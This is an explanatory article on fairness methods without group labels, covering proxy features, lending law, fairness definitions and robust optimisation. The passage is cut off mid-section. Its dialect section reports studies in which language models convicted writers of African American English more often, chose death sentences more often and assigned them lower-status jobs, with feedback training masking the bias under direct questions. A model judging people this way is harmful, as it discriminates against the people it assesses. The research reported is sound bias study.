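# Fairness methods that work without group labels, and the proxy problem

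## Why fairness is attempted without group labels

Fairness methods that work without group labels are used to detect or reduce discrimination by a predictive model when its operator does not know which people belong to which group. Consumer lending is the usual example. A US bank that makes car loans may not discriminate by race, and the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids it to ask an applicant's race. Suppose that, among applicants who would have repaid, the bank's scoring model rejects a larger share of Black people than of white people. The bank has the applications, scores and repayment records, but it cannot compute the difference because it has no record of race.

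Race here is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which law or policy forbids discrimination, and the entries in the missing column are the group labels. The gap is deliberate. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the regulation, held that lenders who could not note an applicant's race would be less likely to use it unlawfully, according to GAO's *Fair Lending* (2008), a study by the auditors of the US Congress. Mortgage law instead requires many lenders to collect and publish the race and sex of applicants. Bank examiners told GAO that the mortgage data helped them identify lenders worth investigating. For other loans they had slower and less reliable methods, such as assuming from a surname that an applicant is Hispanic. Lenders still may not ask about race for these loans, with a few exceptions such as testing their own compliance, according to FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act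 (ECOA)*, a manual chapter for examiners. What counts as discrimination is less settled. Under a rule effective July 2026, the federal regulator no longer reads the act as covering neutral practices with unequal effects, according to Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

### Why the labels are missing

Many organisations could lawfully ask people which groups they belong to but do not. Andrus and Villeneuve report in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that most corporate legal teams advise against collecting sensitive data unless a law requires it. European privacy law encourages this caution by permitting such collection only under strict conditions of consent. Liability is another deterrent, because a company that measures its own discrimination without a plan to fix it creates evidence against itself.

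Privacy is a serious concern in its own right, because a file of people's races can be used for the discrimination it was meant to expose. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at LinkedIn rejected any design that would keep a lasting record linking members to race, even a deliberately scrambled one.

Asking people for their group labels produces incomplete data. LinkedIn runs a voluntary survey and knows the race or ethnicity of about 6% of its US members, and those who answer are self-selected. Osoba and colleagues tried to correct for this self-selection with propensity scores, which adjust for how likely each person was to respond. The corrected estimates got the direction of the bias right, but the team could not reliably calibrate its size.

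Even where the law requires lenders to ask for demographic data, as with mortgages, more than 12% of borrowers do not provide it, according to an analysis by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a non-profit, reported in Fortune (2024). Borrowers' reluctance may not fully explain the missing data. The CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, traced 79% of the mortgage records without demographic data from 2018 to 2022 to a set of outlier lenders. It listed application screens that discourage an answer among the possible causes.

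Other groups are missing from the data because no one created a category for them. A voice assistant may fail on an accent that no form records. Bogen (2024) points out in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* that official definitions of disability can be much narrower than the way people describe themselves. Small groups can also be left out of reports. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools by race and sex in combination, but lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Bogen notes that many combined groups, and Indigenous groups in particular, may fall below that threshold.

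An organisation that cannot measure a disparity tends to learn of it late and from outsiders. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a cycle in which a company deploys a system, individuals expose egregious discrimination, and the company redesigns the system in haste. Less blatant discrimination may never be noticed. They also note that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many US state and local authorities left race out of their case data, which hid how exposed Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities were. However, they doubt that collecting more demographic data is always the solution, because it risks surveillance and putting people in categories they would reject.

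### What counts as fair

To see what the missing group labels would show, suppose an outsider knew the group of each of 200 of the car lender's applicants and which of them would repay. A lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 62 | 34 |
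| Approved, of those who would repay | 54 of 60 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 8 of 40 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Wrong decisions | 14 | 18 |

$\hat{Y}=1$ denotes an approval, $Y=1$ an applicant who would repay, and $G$ the group. The definitions below follow *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024). The first three each require parity, which means that a chosen rate is equal across groups.

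Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b).$$

The lender approves 62% of group A and 34% of group B, a ratio of 0.55. A rule of thumb from US employment regulation treats any ratio under 0.8 as a warning. The usual objection is that even a lender with perfect foresight would fail this test here, approving 60% and 40%. The objection is weaker where the outcomes themselves reflect earlier discrimination. Kenfack and colleagues give the example of an employer who screens on criminal records where biased policing has given one group more of them.

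Equal opportunity compares only the people who deserve a yes:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=b).$$

The lender misses equal opportunity by 20 points, because it approves 90% of the people who would repay in group A and 70% in group B. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default, which are 20% and 10% in the table. Raising group B's two rates to 90% and 20% would satisfy both criteria. The lender would then approve 48 people in group B and 62 in group A, so demographic parity would still fail.

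The Rawlsian goal, after the philosopher John Rawls, sets no rate equal to any other. It picks, from the available models $H$, the one whose worst-served group does best:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \min_{g} \; U_g(h).$$

Here $U_g(h)$ is the benefit that group $g$ gets from model $h$, which most of this literature measures as the model's accuracy on that group. The lender's model is 86% accurate for group A and 82% accurate for group B, so its worst-group performance is 82%.

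Fairness can also be defined without groups. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires that similar people receive similar predictions. Applying it takes a measure of how similar two people are for the task, which Kenfack and colleagues consider hard to obtain in practice.

### Closing a gap and raising the floor

Equality and the Rawlsian goal can favour different models. In the last row, the lender makes 14 errors in group A and 18 in group B. It could equalise these counts by refusing four more good applicants in group A, but nobody in group B would be better off. A second model, built on better data, might make 8 errors in group A and 14 in group B. Both groups would gain, although the gap between them would grow from 4 to 6. A lender that followed the Rawlsian rule would choose this second model, while one that judged models by the gap alone would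 choose the first.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the first kind of change levelling down and argue that common fairness methods routinely produce it. Their objection is strongest in cases like cancer screening, where making a test worse for one group means missed cancers and helps no one else. They would instead require a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum share of true cases found. However, some loss to the better-off group can be unavoidable. If the car lender has money for only 96 loans, each extra approval in group B means one fewer in group A. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these unavoidable losses from needless ones.

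The two aims are easy to confuse, even in surveys of the field. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the Rawlsian goal as minimising the variance of benefit across groups, but that formula describes parity. The lender's levelled-down model, with 18 errors on each side, satisfies it perfectly.

Raising the accuracy of the worst-off group can still make that group's treatment worse, a weakness that matters for nearly every method that lacks labels. Suppose all 14 of the second model's errors in group B are refusals of people who would have repaid. The old model refused 12 such people and also approved 6 who would default. Group B's accuracy rises from 82% to 86%, but its approvals fall from 34 to 26, and the approval rate among its good applicants falls from 70% to 65%. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues review, some methods that improve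 the worst case also bring groups closer on equalized odds, while others leave parity unchanged.

### Two roles for a proxy

Even if the bank's model never receives race, other inputs carry some of the same information. People of similar origin often live near one another, so postcode is correlated with race, and the age at which someone began to program is correlated with gender. Such inputs are called proxy features. The proxy problem is that they can carry a protected attribute's influence into decisions even after the attribute itself is removed.

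An auditor who lacks group labels can also use proxy features, for example by comparing outcomes by postcode to learn something about racial disparities. Bogen observes that policymakers already expect companies to search for features correlated with protected characteristics and remove them from their models, and that the same features may help measure disparities.

A lender's model can treat everyone within a district alike and still approve one group more often than another. Suppose two districts have 100 applicants each. North has 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and South has the reverse. The model approves 60% of applicants in North and 30% in South, regardless of group. Group A's approval rate is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%, and group B's is 36%, so the 30-point gap between districts produces an 18-point gap between groups.

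A different lender ignores districts but favours group A directly, approving 54% of its members and 36% of group B's. An auditor who sees only addresses finds approval rates of 50.4% in North and 39.6% in South, a gap of 10.8 points. In both cases the original gap is multiplied by 0.6, which is the difference between group A's share of North (80%) and its share of South (20%). A feature therefore allows discrimination against a group to the same degree that it helps identify the people who need protection. If each district were half group A and half group B, the factor would be zero, so no model could discriminate through the address and no auditor could use it to detect discrimination.

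The auditor also gets the size of the gap wrong at both lenders. The true gap is 18 points at each, but the auditor estimates 30 at the first and 10.8 at the second. Bogen therefore advises analysts who have measured bias against applicants from majority-Black postcodes to report it as that, and to keep it separate from claims about Black applicants.

### The routes, and where labels enter

The simplest approach is to remove the protected attribute, and perhaps its proxy features, from the model's inputs. Other methods keep the inputs and focus on the model's errors. Ordinary training minimises the mean loss over all examples, so a model can perform badly on a small group without raising the mean much. These methods either give more weight to the cases the model gets wrong or guard against a high loss in any sufficiently large subset, on the assumption that the neglected group is among the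 high-loss cases. Most of them pursue the Rawlsian goal of improving results for the worst-off group.

Developers can also build substitute groups from observed data, such as clusters of similar applicants or values of a correlated feature, and enforce parity between them. Or they can infer each person's group membership. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), for instance, uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Both approaches require the substitute or inferred groups to match the true ones closely enough, and developers have little way to check this without any labels.

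People use "without group labels" loosely, so it helps to specify when a method needs the labels. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed adjusting a finished model by giving each group its own cut-off score. For the car lender, a lower cut-off for group B could raise that group's rate from 70% to 90%. But the lender would have to know every applicant's group, and it is not allowed to ask.

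Adversarial debiasing, another technique that Kenfack and colleagues describe, needs group labels only during training. A second network learns to predict each person's group from the main model's output, while the main model learns to make decisions from which the group is hard to predict. The developer can then discard the second network and keep the main model. That model is group-blind, meaning that it does not receive the protected attribute when it makes decisions, although its training used the attribute. An organisation with labels for a consenting sample could train such a model and apply it to everyone.

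Methods that act on errors can go further and do without group labels in both training and use, but their developers then can't check whether the gap closed on the training data. Researchers usually test fully label-free methods on public datasets that include sex or race. They withhold those labels from the algorithm, then use them to score the result. The car lender has no such labels, so it can't score its results this way.

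## Removing protected attributes and proxy features from a model's inputs

Researchers use the term "fairness through unawareness" for withholding the protected attribute from a model. The car lender does this by default, since it has no record of race. Proxy features can still carry the attribute's influence, so lenders often screen their data for them too. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites interviews in which practitioners described green, yellow and red lists of variables and complained that regulators give no concrete guidance on where to draw the lines.

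### What deletion leaves behind

Suppose that half of the car lender's applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and that repayment depends only on group: 70% of group A and 30% of group B repay. A model that receives each applicant's group predicts these rates, so the groups' average scores differ by 40 percentage points. The lender then removes group from the inputs, which leaves only the applicant's district. North is home to 90% of group A, and South is home to 90% of group B.

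The retrained model predicts each district's repayment rate, which is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% in North and 34% in South. The difference between districts is 32 points, or 0.8 times the original 40-point gap between groups, because each district contains people from both groups. The same mixing shrinks the difference again when the lender averages the scores by group. Group A's average is 0.9 × 66% + 0.1 × 34% = 62.8%, and group B's is 37.2%. The gap is now 25.6 points, so 64% (0.8 × 0.8) of the original gap remains after the deletion.

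The calculation works for any set of remaining features $X$. If $G$ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else, and the outcome depends only on $G$, then

$$\frac{\text{gap after deletion}}{\text{gap before deletion}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(P(G=1 \mid X)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of the variation in group membership that the remaining features explain. It is 0 if they contain no information about the group and 1 if they identify everyone's group exactly. In this example, it is also the share of the model's explanatory power that remains, because only group membership predicted repayment. Deleting more inputs to shrink the gap further would therefore make the predictions worse by the same proportion.

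Decisions can preserve more of the gap between groups than scores do. If the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment exceeds 50%, it approves everyone in North and nobody in South. That means it approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a gap of 80 points, compared with 100 points if the model had known the groups. The members of group A who live in South are now refused loans because of who their neighbours are.

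When several features carry the same information about a protected attribute, the data contain a redundant encoding of it, and deleting any one of them may change little. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's bank, which also matches the group for 90% of people and is independent of district within each group. District and bank together preserve 78% of the gap. Deleting district lowers that only to 64%.

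Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, used real records to train a model to predict whether people released from prison in a Florida county would be arrested again within two years. The model received age, sex, severity of the charge, number of prior offences and length of stay, but not race. Its average score was 0.543 for the 3,175 African Americans and 0.438 for the 2,103 white people. To find the features responsible, they trained a second model to predict race from the same inputs. They then used both models to calculate which small change in the mix of African American cases would most reduce the gap between the two groups. The calculated change varied strongly with the number of prior offences and hardly at all with length of stay.

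Prior offences also predict arrest, so this analysis cannot show whether the model uses them as a substitute for race or for the information they record. The answer was clear in the lender example because district was related to repayment only through group. Real features are seldom that simple, and this causes much of the disagreement about how to define a proxy.

### Race in medical images

Proxies are harder to look for in an X-ray than in a table because an X-ray has no columns to inspect. Radiologists have generally believed that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image models to predict patients' self-reported race from several public and private collections of scans. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member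 of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. AUC stayed high on X-rays and CT scans from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the image models' ability to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and recorded diseases reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65, while the image models exceeded 0.95. Blurring the images lowered the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72. However, the models still predicted race from images filtered until no anatomy was visible.

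The 2021 preprint of the same work, *Reading Race* by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, includes an experiment closer to the case of a group-blind model. The team trained a network only to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race from the network's internal features. The AUC was 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.86 for Black patients. The network's features therefore contained a good deal of information about race, even though it had never been given race. The experiment does not show that the disease predictions depended on that information.

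The images are also an extreme case of redundant encoding, so deleting a proxy feature is not a practical option for data like these. When Banerjee and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine squares and blanked out any one of them, the AUC for identifying white patients stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square visible, it was between 0.60 and 0.88. The team could suppress the prediction of race only by degrading the images so badly that they expected diagnosis to suffer too, and often so badly that a radiologist could no longer use them.

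Race is harder to predict from some kinds of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately but race poorly, and the race predictions did not transfer well between institutions. Any success at predicting race seemed to come from predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. A smaller chest X-ray study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race, which Gichoya and colleagues suspect reflects how its models were trained.

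### Dialect in language models

Dialect can reveal a writer's group even when nobody mentions it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They put each text into prompts about its writer and compared the probabilities that language models gave to different adjectives. Because the paired texts had the same meaning, any difference in these probabilities within a pair came from dialect. Tests on unpaired tweets gave broadly similar results.

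"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a text the defendant had written, they convicted in 68.7% of cases if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death, they chose death in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. The models also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

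The usual remedies, training on human feedback and using larger models, did little to reduce this prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. GPT-3.5's associations were much more favourable when they asked directly about African Americans, but its associations with African American English did not differ significantly from GPT-3's in strength or favourability. Larger models showed less prejudice when a prompt named the group and more when only the dialect revealed it. A developer who tests a model by naming groups could therefore wrongly conclude that training had fixed the problem.

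Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the paired test on three newer models in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. Each model rated the tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they gave worse scores to those in African American English, though the differences were mostly small to moderate. The differences grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet together, as it might when ranking job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. Other versions of LLaMA, one of the three model families, did not show this increase consistently.

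In the side-by-side test, two of the three models showed larger differences when the prompt named the dialects. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models are more favourable when race is explicit, but Hofmann and colleagues' prompts asked about African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues' prompts labelled the dialect of a tweet. Kondapally and colleagues also retrained one LLaMA model to give the African American English version of each tweet the same score as the standard version. This reduced the average difference for about half of the traits and increased it for others.

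The most recent of these experiments shows that dialect can be a proxy for more than race. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on 260 sentences, each in four kinds of English, and asked what sort of tenant, neighbour or roommate the speaker would be. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both raised the probability of negative adjectives compared with standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which is associated with the same nationality and race as Pidgin but has more prestige, lowered it. The effects were small, only modestly larger than those from changing a speaker's favourite colour. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions of the sentences, and two native speakers checked them.

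The X-ray studies showed that models could recover race, but not that their diagnoses depended on it. The dialect experiments are evidence of dependence, because the outputs changed when researchers changed only the proxy. But the judgements were artificial, and the models were either open-weight systems or commercial ones that OpenAI has since replaced, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

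### Ways to find proxy features

An analyst who has group labels for at least a sample can begin by measuring how closely each feature is associated with the group. Correlation is the most familiar measure, but it detects only an overall tendency for one variable to rise or fall with the other. If a group is concentrated at middle incomes, the correlation between income and group may be close to zero.

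Mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the group, can detect a relationship of any shape. But it averages over everyone in the data, so a feature value that identifies the group of a few people with near certainty contributes little. Sharma found an example in the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. About 95% of the 295 people born in the Philippines belonged to the category "Asian-Pacific Islander". Yet being born in the United States had higher mutual information with that category, because it made membership slightly less likely for almost 44,000 people.

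Another approach is to train a classifier to predict the group from all of the model's inputs together, as the medical imaging researchers did. This can find combinations of features that reveal the group even when each feature looks harmless separately. However, it does not identify which features to remove, and it can detect group information that the lender's model does not use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes a test that is closer to the model's behaviour. It trains a second classifier to predict the group from feature attributions, which estimate how much each input contributed to each prediction. If this classifier can distinguish the groups, the model is treating them differently by the test's definition.

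Causal definitions try to separate a feature's legitimate uses from its role as a substitute for the group. Sharma describes one from work at the Federal Reserve, which counts a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. District in the lender example meets this definition because it does not help predict repayment once group is known. Prior offences would not meet it if they helped predict arrest among people of the same race. Under this definition, a feature with even a little predictive value of its own is not a proxy, however strongly it reveals the group, and the same feature can be a proxy when predicting one outcome but not another.

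Kilbertus and colleagues, in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), leave more to the analyst's judgement. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks which consequences of the protected attribute count as proxies, such as a name on a CV. A model with prediction $R$ is free of discrimination through a proxy $V$ if setting $V$ to different values leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

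$$P(R \mid do(V=v)) = P(R \mid do(V=v')) \quad \text{for all } v, v'.$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone changes the proxy rather than comparing people who already differ in it. The paired-tweet experiments do roughly this for dialect. For features such as income or district, the analyst usually cannot run the experiment and has to rely on the diagram. Kilbertus and colleagues showed that two different diagrams can produce identical data but lead to different conclusions about whether a model discriminates.

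In 2017, Datta and colleagues defined a program as using a proxy if one of its intermediate calculations is both strongly associated with the protected attribute and influential on the final decision. To measure influence, they replace the result of that calculation with a random value and see how often the decision changes. A calculation may draw on several inputs, so the definition covers a model that combines district and bank to infer someone's group. It excludes an input that reveals group membership but has no effect on decisions. The method suits decision trees and linear models, whose steps an analyst can list. A person must still decide whether any proxy it finds has an acceptable justification.

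### The distributional proxy test

Sharma's own test looks for the most revealing part of a feature. The analyst divides the feature into regions, such as ten equal-sized income bands or the separate values of "country of birth", and calculates the share of people in each region who belong to the group. The feature counts as a proxy if the highest of these shares reaches a threshold $T$:

$$\max_{R} P(G=1 \mid X \in R) \ge T, \qquad T = \frac{Bp}{1-p+Bp}.$$

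Here $p$ is the group's share of the whole population and $B$ is the strength of evidence the analyst requires. A region provides evidence of strength $B$ if group members are $B$ times as likely as other people to fall in it. With $B = 19$, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that makes up half of the population and about 0.37 for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 0.95 would protect small groups much less, since a feature would need evidence of strength 614 to count as a proxy for the 3% group.

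To compare this test with other measures, Sharma generated artificial features for a group that made up 20% of the population. The membership rate rose smoothly with one feature and jumped in a narrow band in the middle of another. For a third, it depended on a value that only 1% of people had. All three features had a region where the true membership rate was about 0.83, the threshold for $B = 19$.

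| Measure | Smooth rise | Middle band | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest membership rate | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Mutual information | 0.204 | 0.098 | 0.009 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Correlation (absolute) | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The highest membership rate was similar in size across the three features, although the average estimate was slightly below the threshold for each. AUC and correlation almost entirely missed the middle band. On the Adult data, the test identified "husband" as a proxy for male and "wife" as a proxy for female. It also identified the countries of birth that reveal membership in the Asian-Pacific Islander category.

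These results depend on the analyst's choice of region width and $B$. Narrow regions catch small pockets but also produce high shares by chance, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval. No legal or scientific standard sets the value of $B$. Sharma suggests using features that lenders already accept as reference points, such as credit scores, which differ between groups.

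The test also requires each person's group membership, which the car lender lacks. Sharma proposes using estimates such as BISG and lowering the threshold to allow for their errors. If an estimator gives group members an average probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, a region where 95% of people belong to the group will appear to have 86%. But this correction assumes that the estimator's errors are unrelated to the feature being tested, so it fails for postcode, one of the features a lender would most want to check, because BISG uses the address.

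### Passing one feature at a time

A feature can pass Sharma's test and still carry much of the influence of group membership. In the lender example, the highest membership rate in any district is 90%, which is below the 95% threshold for $B = 19$. District therefore passes, even though it preserves 64% of the gap. The test is meant to catch values that nearly identify a group, and it can miss a moderate association that affects many people. In the Adult data, 89% of the 22,379 people with the most common married status were men, compared with 67% overall, and this value also passed.

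Combinations of features are a larger problem. District and bank each match the group for 90% of people, and each passes the test on its own. But among people who live in North and use the bank typical of group A, 98.8% belong to group A, well above the threshold.

Two features can together reveal a person's group completely even when neither reveals anything alone. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and half of each lives in North and half in South. Members of group A use the first bank if they live in North and the second if they live in South, while members of group B do the opposite. Knowing only a person's district or only their bank leaves a 50% chance of guessing their group, but knowing both identifies it every time. Any test that examines features one at a time will miss this pair.

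An analyst could test combinations, but 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Each added feature also divides the data into smaller regions, where high shares arise by chance. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers only single features and leaves combinations to separate checks of the model's effects on each group. Sharma also notes that when creditworthiness differs between groups, the combinations that reveal the group may be the ones that predict repayment. Removing all of them could leave a lender with little to predict from.

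### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

Sharma also offers an alternative to deletion. Length of credit history helps to predict repayment, for example, but a very long history reveals that an applicant is old. A lender could cap the recorded length so that the feature keeps some of its value without identifying the oldest applicants. Sharma's feature adjuster automates this idea by adding a correction to each person's value:

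$$x_{\text{adj}} = x + g(z).$$

Here $x$ is the original proxy feature, $z$ is the person's other features, and $g$ is a function that the adjuster learns. Training lowers a smoothed version of the highest membership rate while penalising large corrections. Training uses group labels, but the finished adjuster does not need them. The lender then trains its model on the adjusted feature and the other features. It is unsettled whether the law permits this use of group data during development.

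On artificial data, every feature that had counted as a proxy passed the test after adjustment. Sharma measured how much each feature raised a model's AUC compared with deleting the feature. When the proxy was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68% to 90% of that improvement.

Sharma also tried the method on a model that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000. Education counted as a proxy for the census category "some other race", because people in this category made up at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, compared with 11.7% of the whole population. With one setting of the adjuster, the highest membership rate fell from 0.294 to 0.161, and education kept about three-quarters of its contribution to accuracy. Adding random noise to education removed nearly all of that contribution before the rate had fallen to 0.161. However, education counted as a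 proxy only because Sharma set $B$ at 3 for this example. At the value of 19 used elsewhere, the threshold would have been about 0.72, and education would not have needed adjusting.

A more basic limitation is that the adjuster's correction, $g(z)$, depends only on features that the lender's model also receives, so a sufficiently flexible model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original value exactly. The adjusted feature reveals less by itself, but the full set of inputs contains the same information as before. This may help to explain why adjustment reduces accuracy so much less than noise, which destroys information. Sharma evaluates the adjuster by the highest membership rate and by AUC. Neither measures the gap in predictions between groups, so the experiments do not show that adjustment makes a model's decisions more equal.

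Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. A lender has an interest in a procedure that lets it keep a predictive feature and document that the feature passed a test.

### Lost accuracy and wider gaps

Removing education entirely lowered the income model's AUC only slightly, from 0.896 to 0.887, presumably because occupation and other inputs carry much of the same information. On the artificial data, where the proxy was a strong predictor and had fewer substitutes, removing it lowered the AUC by 0.042 to 0.051. When other features can replace what the lender deletes, the model loses little accuracy, but group membership also keeps most of its influence on the predictions.

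Deleting an input can also create a disparity where none existed. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants and a 70% repayment rate, but members of group B tend to have shorter credit histories, perhaps because banks served them poorly in the past.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | 80 people, 80% repay | 20 people, 90% repay |
| Short history | 20 people, 30% repay | 80 people, 65% repay |
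| All applicants | 70% repay | 70% repay |

A short history is a bad sign in group A and a much weaker one in group B. A model that receives both group and history can learn this, and its average score is 70% for each group. A model that receives only history predicts 82% for everyone with a long one and 58% for everyone with a short one. Its average score is 77.2% for group A and 62.8% for group B, so removing group from the inputs creates a gap of 14.4 points. However, only the group-blind model treats people with the same history alike, so the two models satisfy different ideas of fairness. A developer could force the group-blind model's averages to be equal, but that can have perverse effects on people within each group.

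The effect of deletion also depends on who makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) analyses a person who sees a model's prediction, knows the individual's group and starts with exaggerated beliefs about group differences. For example, a loan officer might think that 80% of group A and 40% of group B repay, when the true rates are 65% and 55%. If the groups are equally large, a group-blind model reports 60% for otherwise similar applicants from either group. That figure matches the officer's own average, so it gives the officer no reason to reconsider the 40-point difference. A model that reports 65% for group A and 55% for group B would move the officer's estimates towards the true difference of 10 points.

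Gillis and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to estimate test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education. The researchers also showed participants the average score of similar test-takers, randomly varying whether it combined men and women or covered only the test-taker's gender. With the combined average, participants predicted lower scores for women than for men, although the women had scored higher. With separate averages, the difference in their predictions was indistinguishable from zero. In this preliminary analysis, participants seemed to have misjudged how the relationship between education, age and maths ability differs between men and women, rather than rated women below men with the same profile. The combined average did not correct this mistake.

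## Guarding every group above a chosen size

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) changes what a model's training minimises and leaves its inputs alone. It minimises the mean loss under the reweighting of the data that makes this loss highest, within limits the developer sets, rather than the ordinary mean loss over the data. With suitable limits, this worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss of any group above a chosen size, so lowering it can protect groups that nobody has identified. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applied this existing technique to fairness. Its motivating example was a speech recogniser that is accurate overall but often misrecognises the speech of people with minority accents.

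### Why a small group counts for little

Suppose group $k$ makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of users and has an average loss of $R_k(\theta)$ under a model with parameters $\theta$. Average-loss training minimises

$$R(\theta) = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k(\theta).$$

Each group counts in proportion to its size. If group B makes up 10% of users, training will raise group B's loss by 8 points to lower everyone else's by 1, because 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 8.

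Such trade-offs arise when one model cannot fit both groups well. Hashimoto and colleagues give an extreme case in which the model is a single number for everyone. All users in group A want −1 and all users in group B want 1. Each user's loss is the distance between the model's number and the one they want. Setting the number to 0 would give everyone a loss of 1. But if group A makes up 51% of users, the average loss is lowest at −1, where group A has no loss and group B has a loss of 2.

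Small groups can also lose out when training stops too early. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training can pass through a long phase in which the model learns little beyond the majority's traits, and derives a minimum amount of extra training the model then needs. If training stops early, the model's predictions could differ between groups by more than the recorded outcomes do. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes this kind of exaggeration in automated scoring of work by English-language learners.

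### How a neglected group shrinks

Poor service can change the data as well. People who get bad results from a speech recogniser may stop using it, and the developer then retrains it on those who remain. Hashimoto and colleagues call the resulting growth in inequality disparity amplification. In their model, the expected number of users from group $k$ changes from one round to the next as follows:

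$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k.$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, $b_k$ is the number of new users who join each round, and $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction of existing users who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises. Suppose 1,000 people from each group join every round and the fraction who stay equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate on group A and 80% accurate on group B, group A levels off at 10,000 users and group B at 5,000. Group B then supplies a third of the training data instead of half, so its loss counts for less when the developer trains the next model.

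Starting with equal groups and equal losses does not prevent this. In a version of the single-number example with squared losses, Hashimoto and colleagues show that an even split is unstable for a plausible retention function. A small surplus of users from one group moves the number towards that group. This lowers the group's loss, so more of its members stay and the surplus grows.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation platform that starts with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. Users leave when the platform does not recommend a relevant item, and a new user replaces each one. The second group eventually falls to 8.9% of users. Two of the simulation's assumptions contribute to this decline along with the recommender. The second group is less interested in the item on average, and each group attracts newcomers in proportion to its current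 size.

### How the method works

The developer first chooses $\alpha$, the smallest share of the population a group must have to be protected. The method needs no other information about the groups, not even how many there are.

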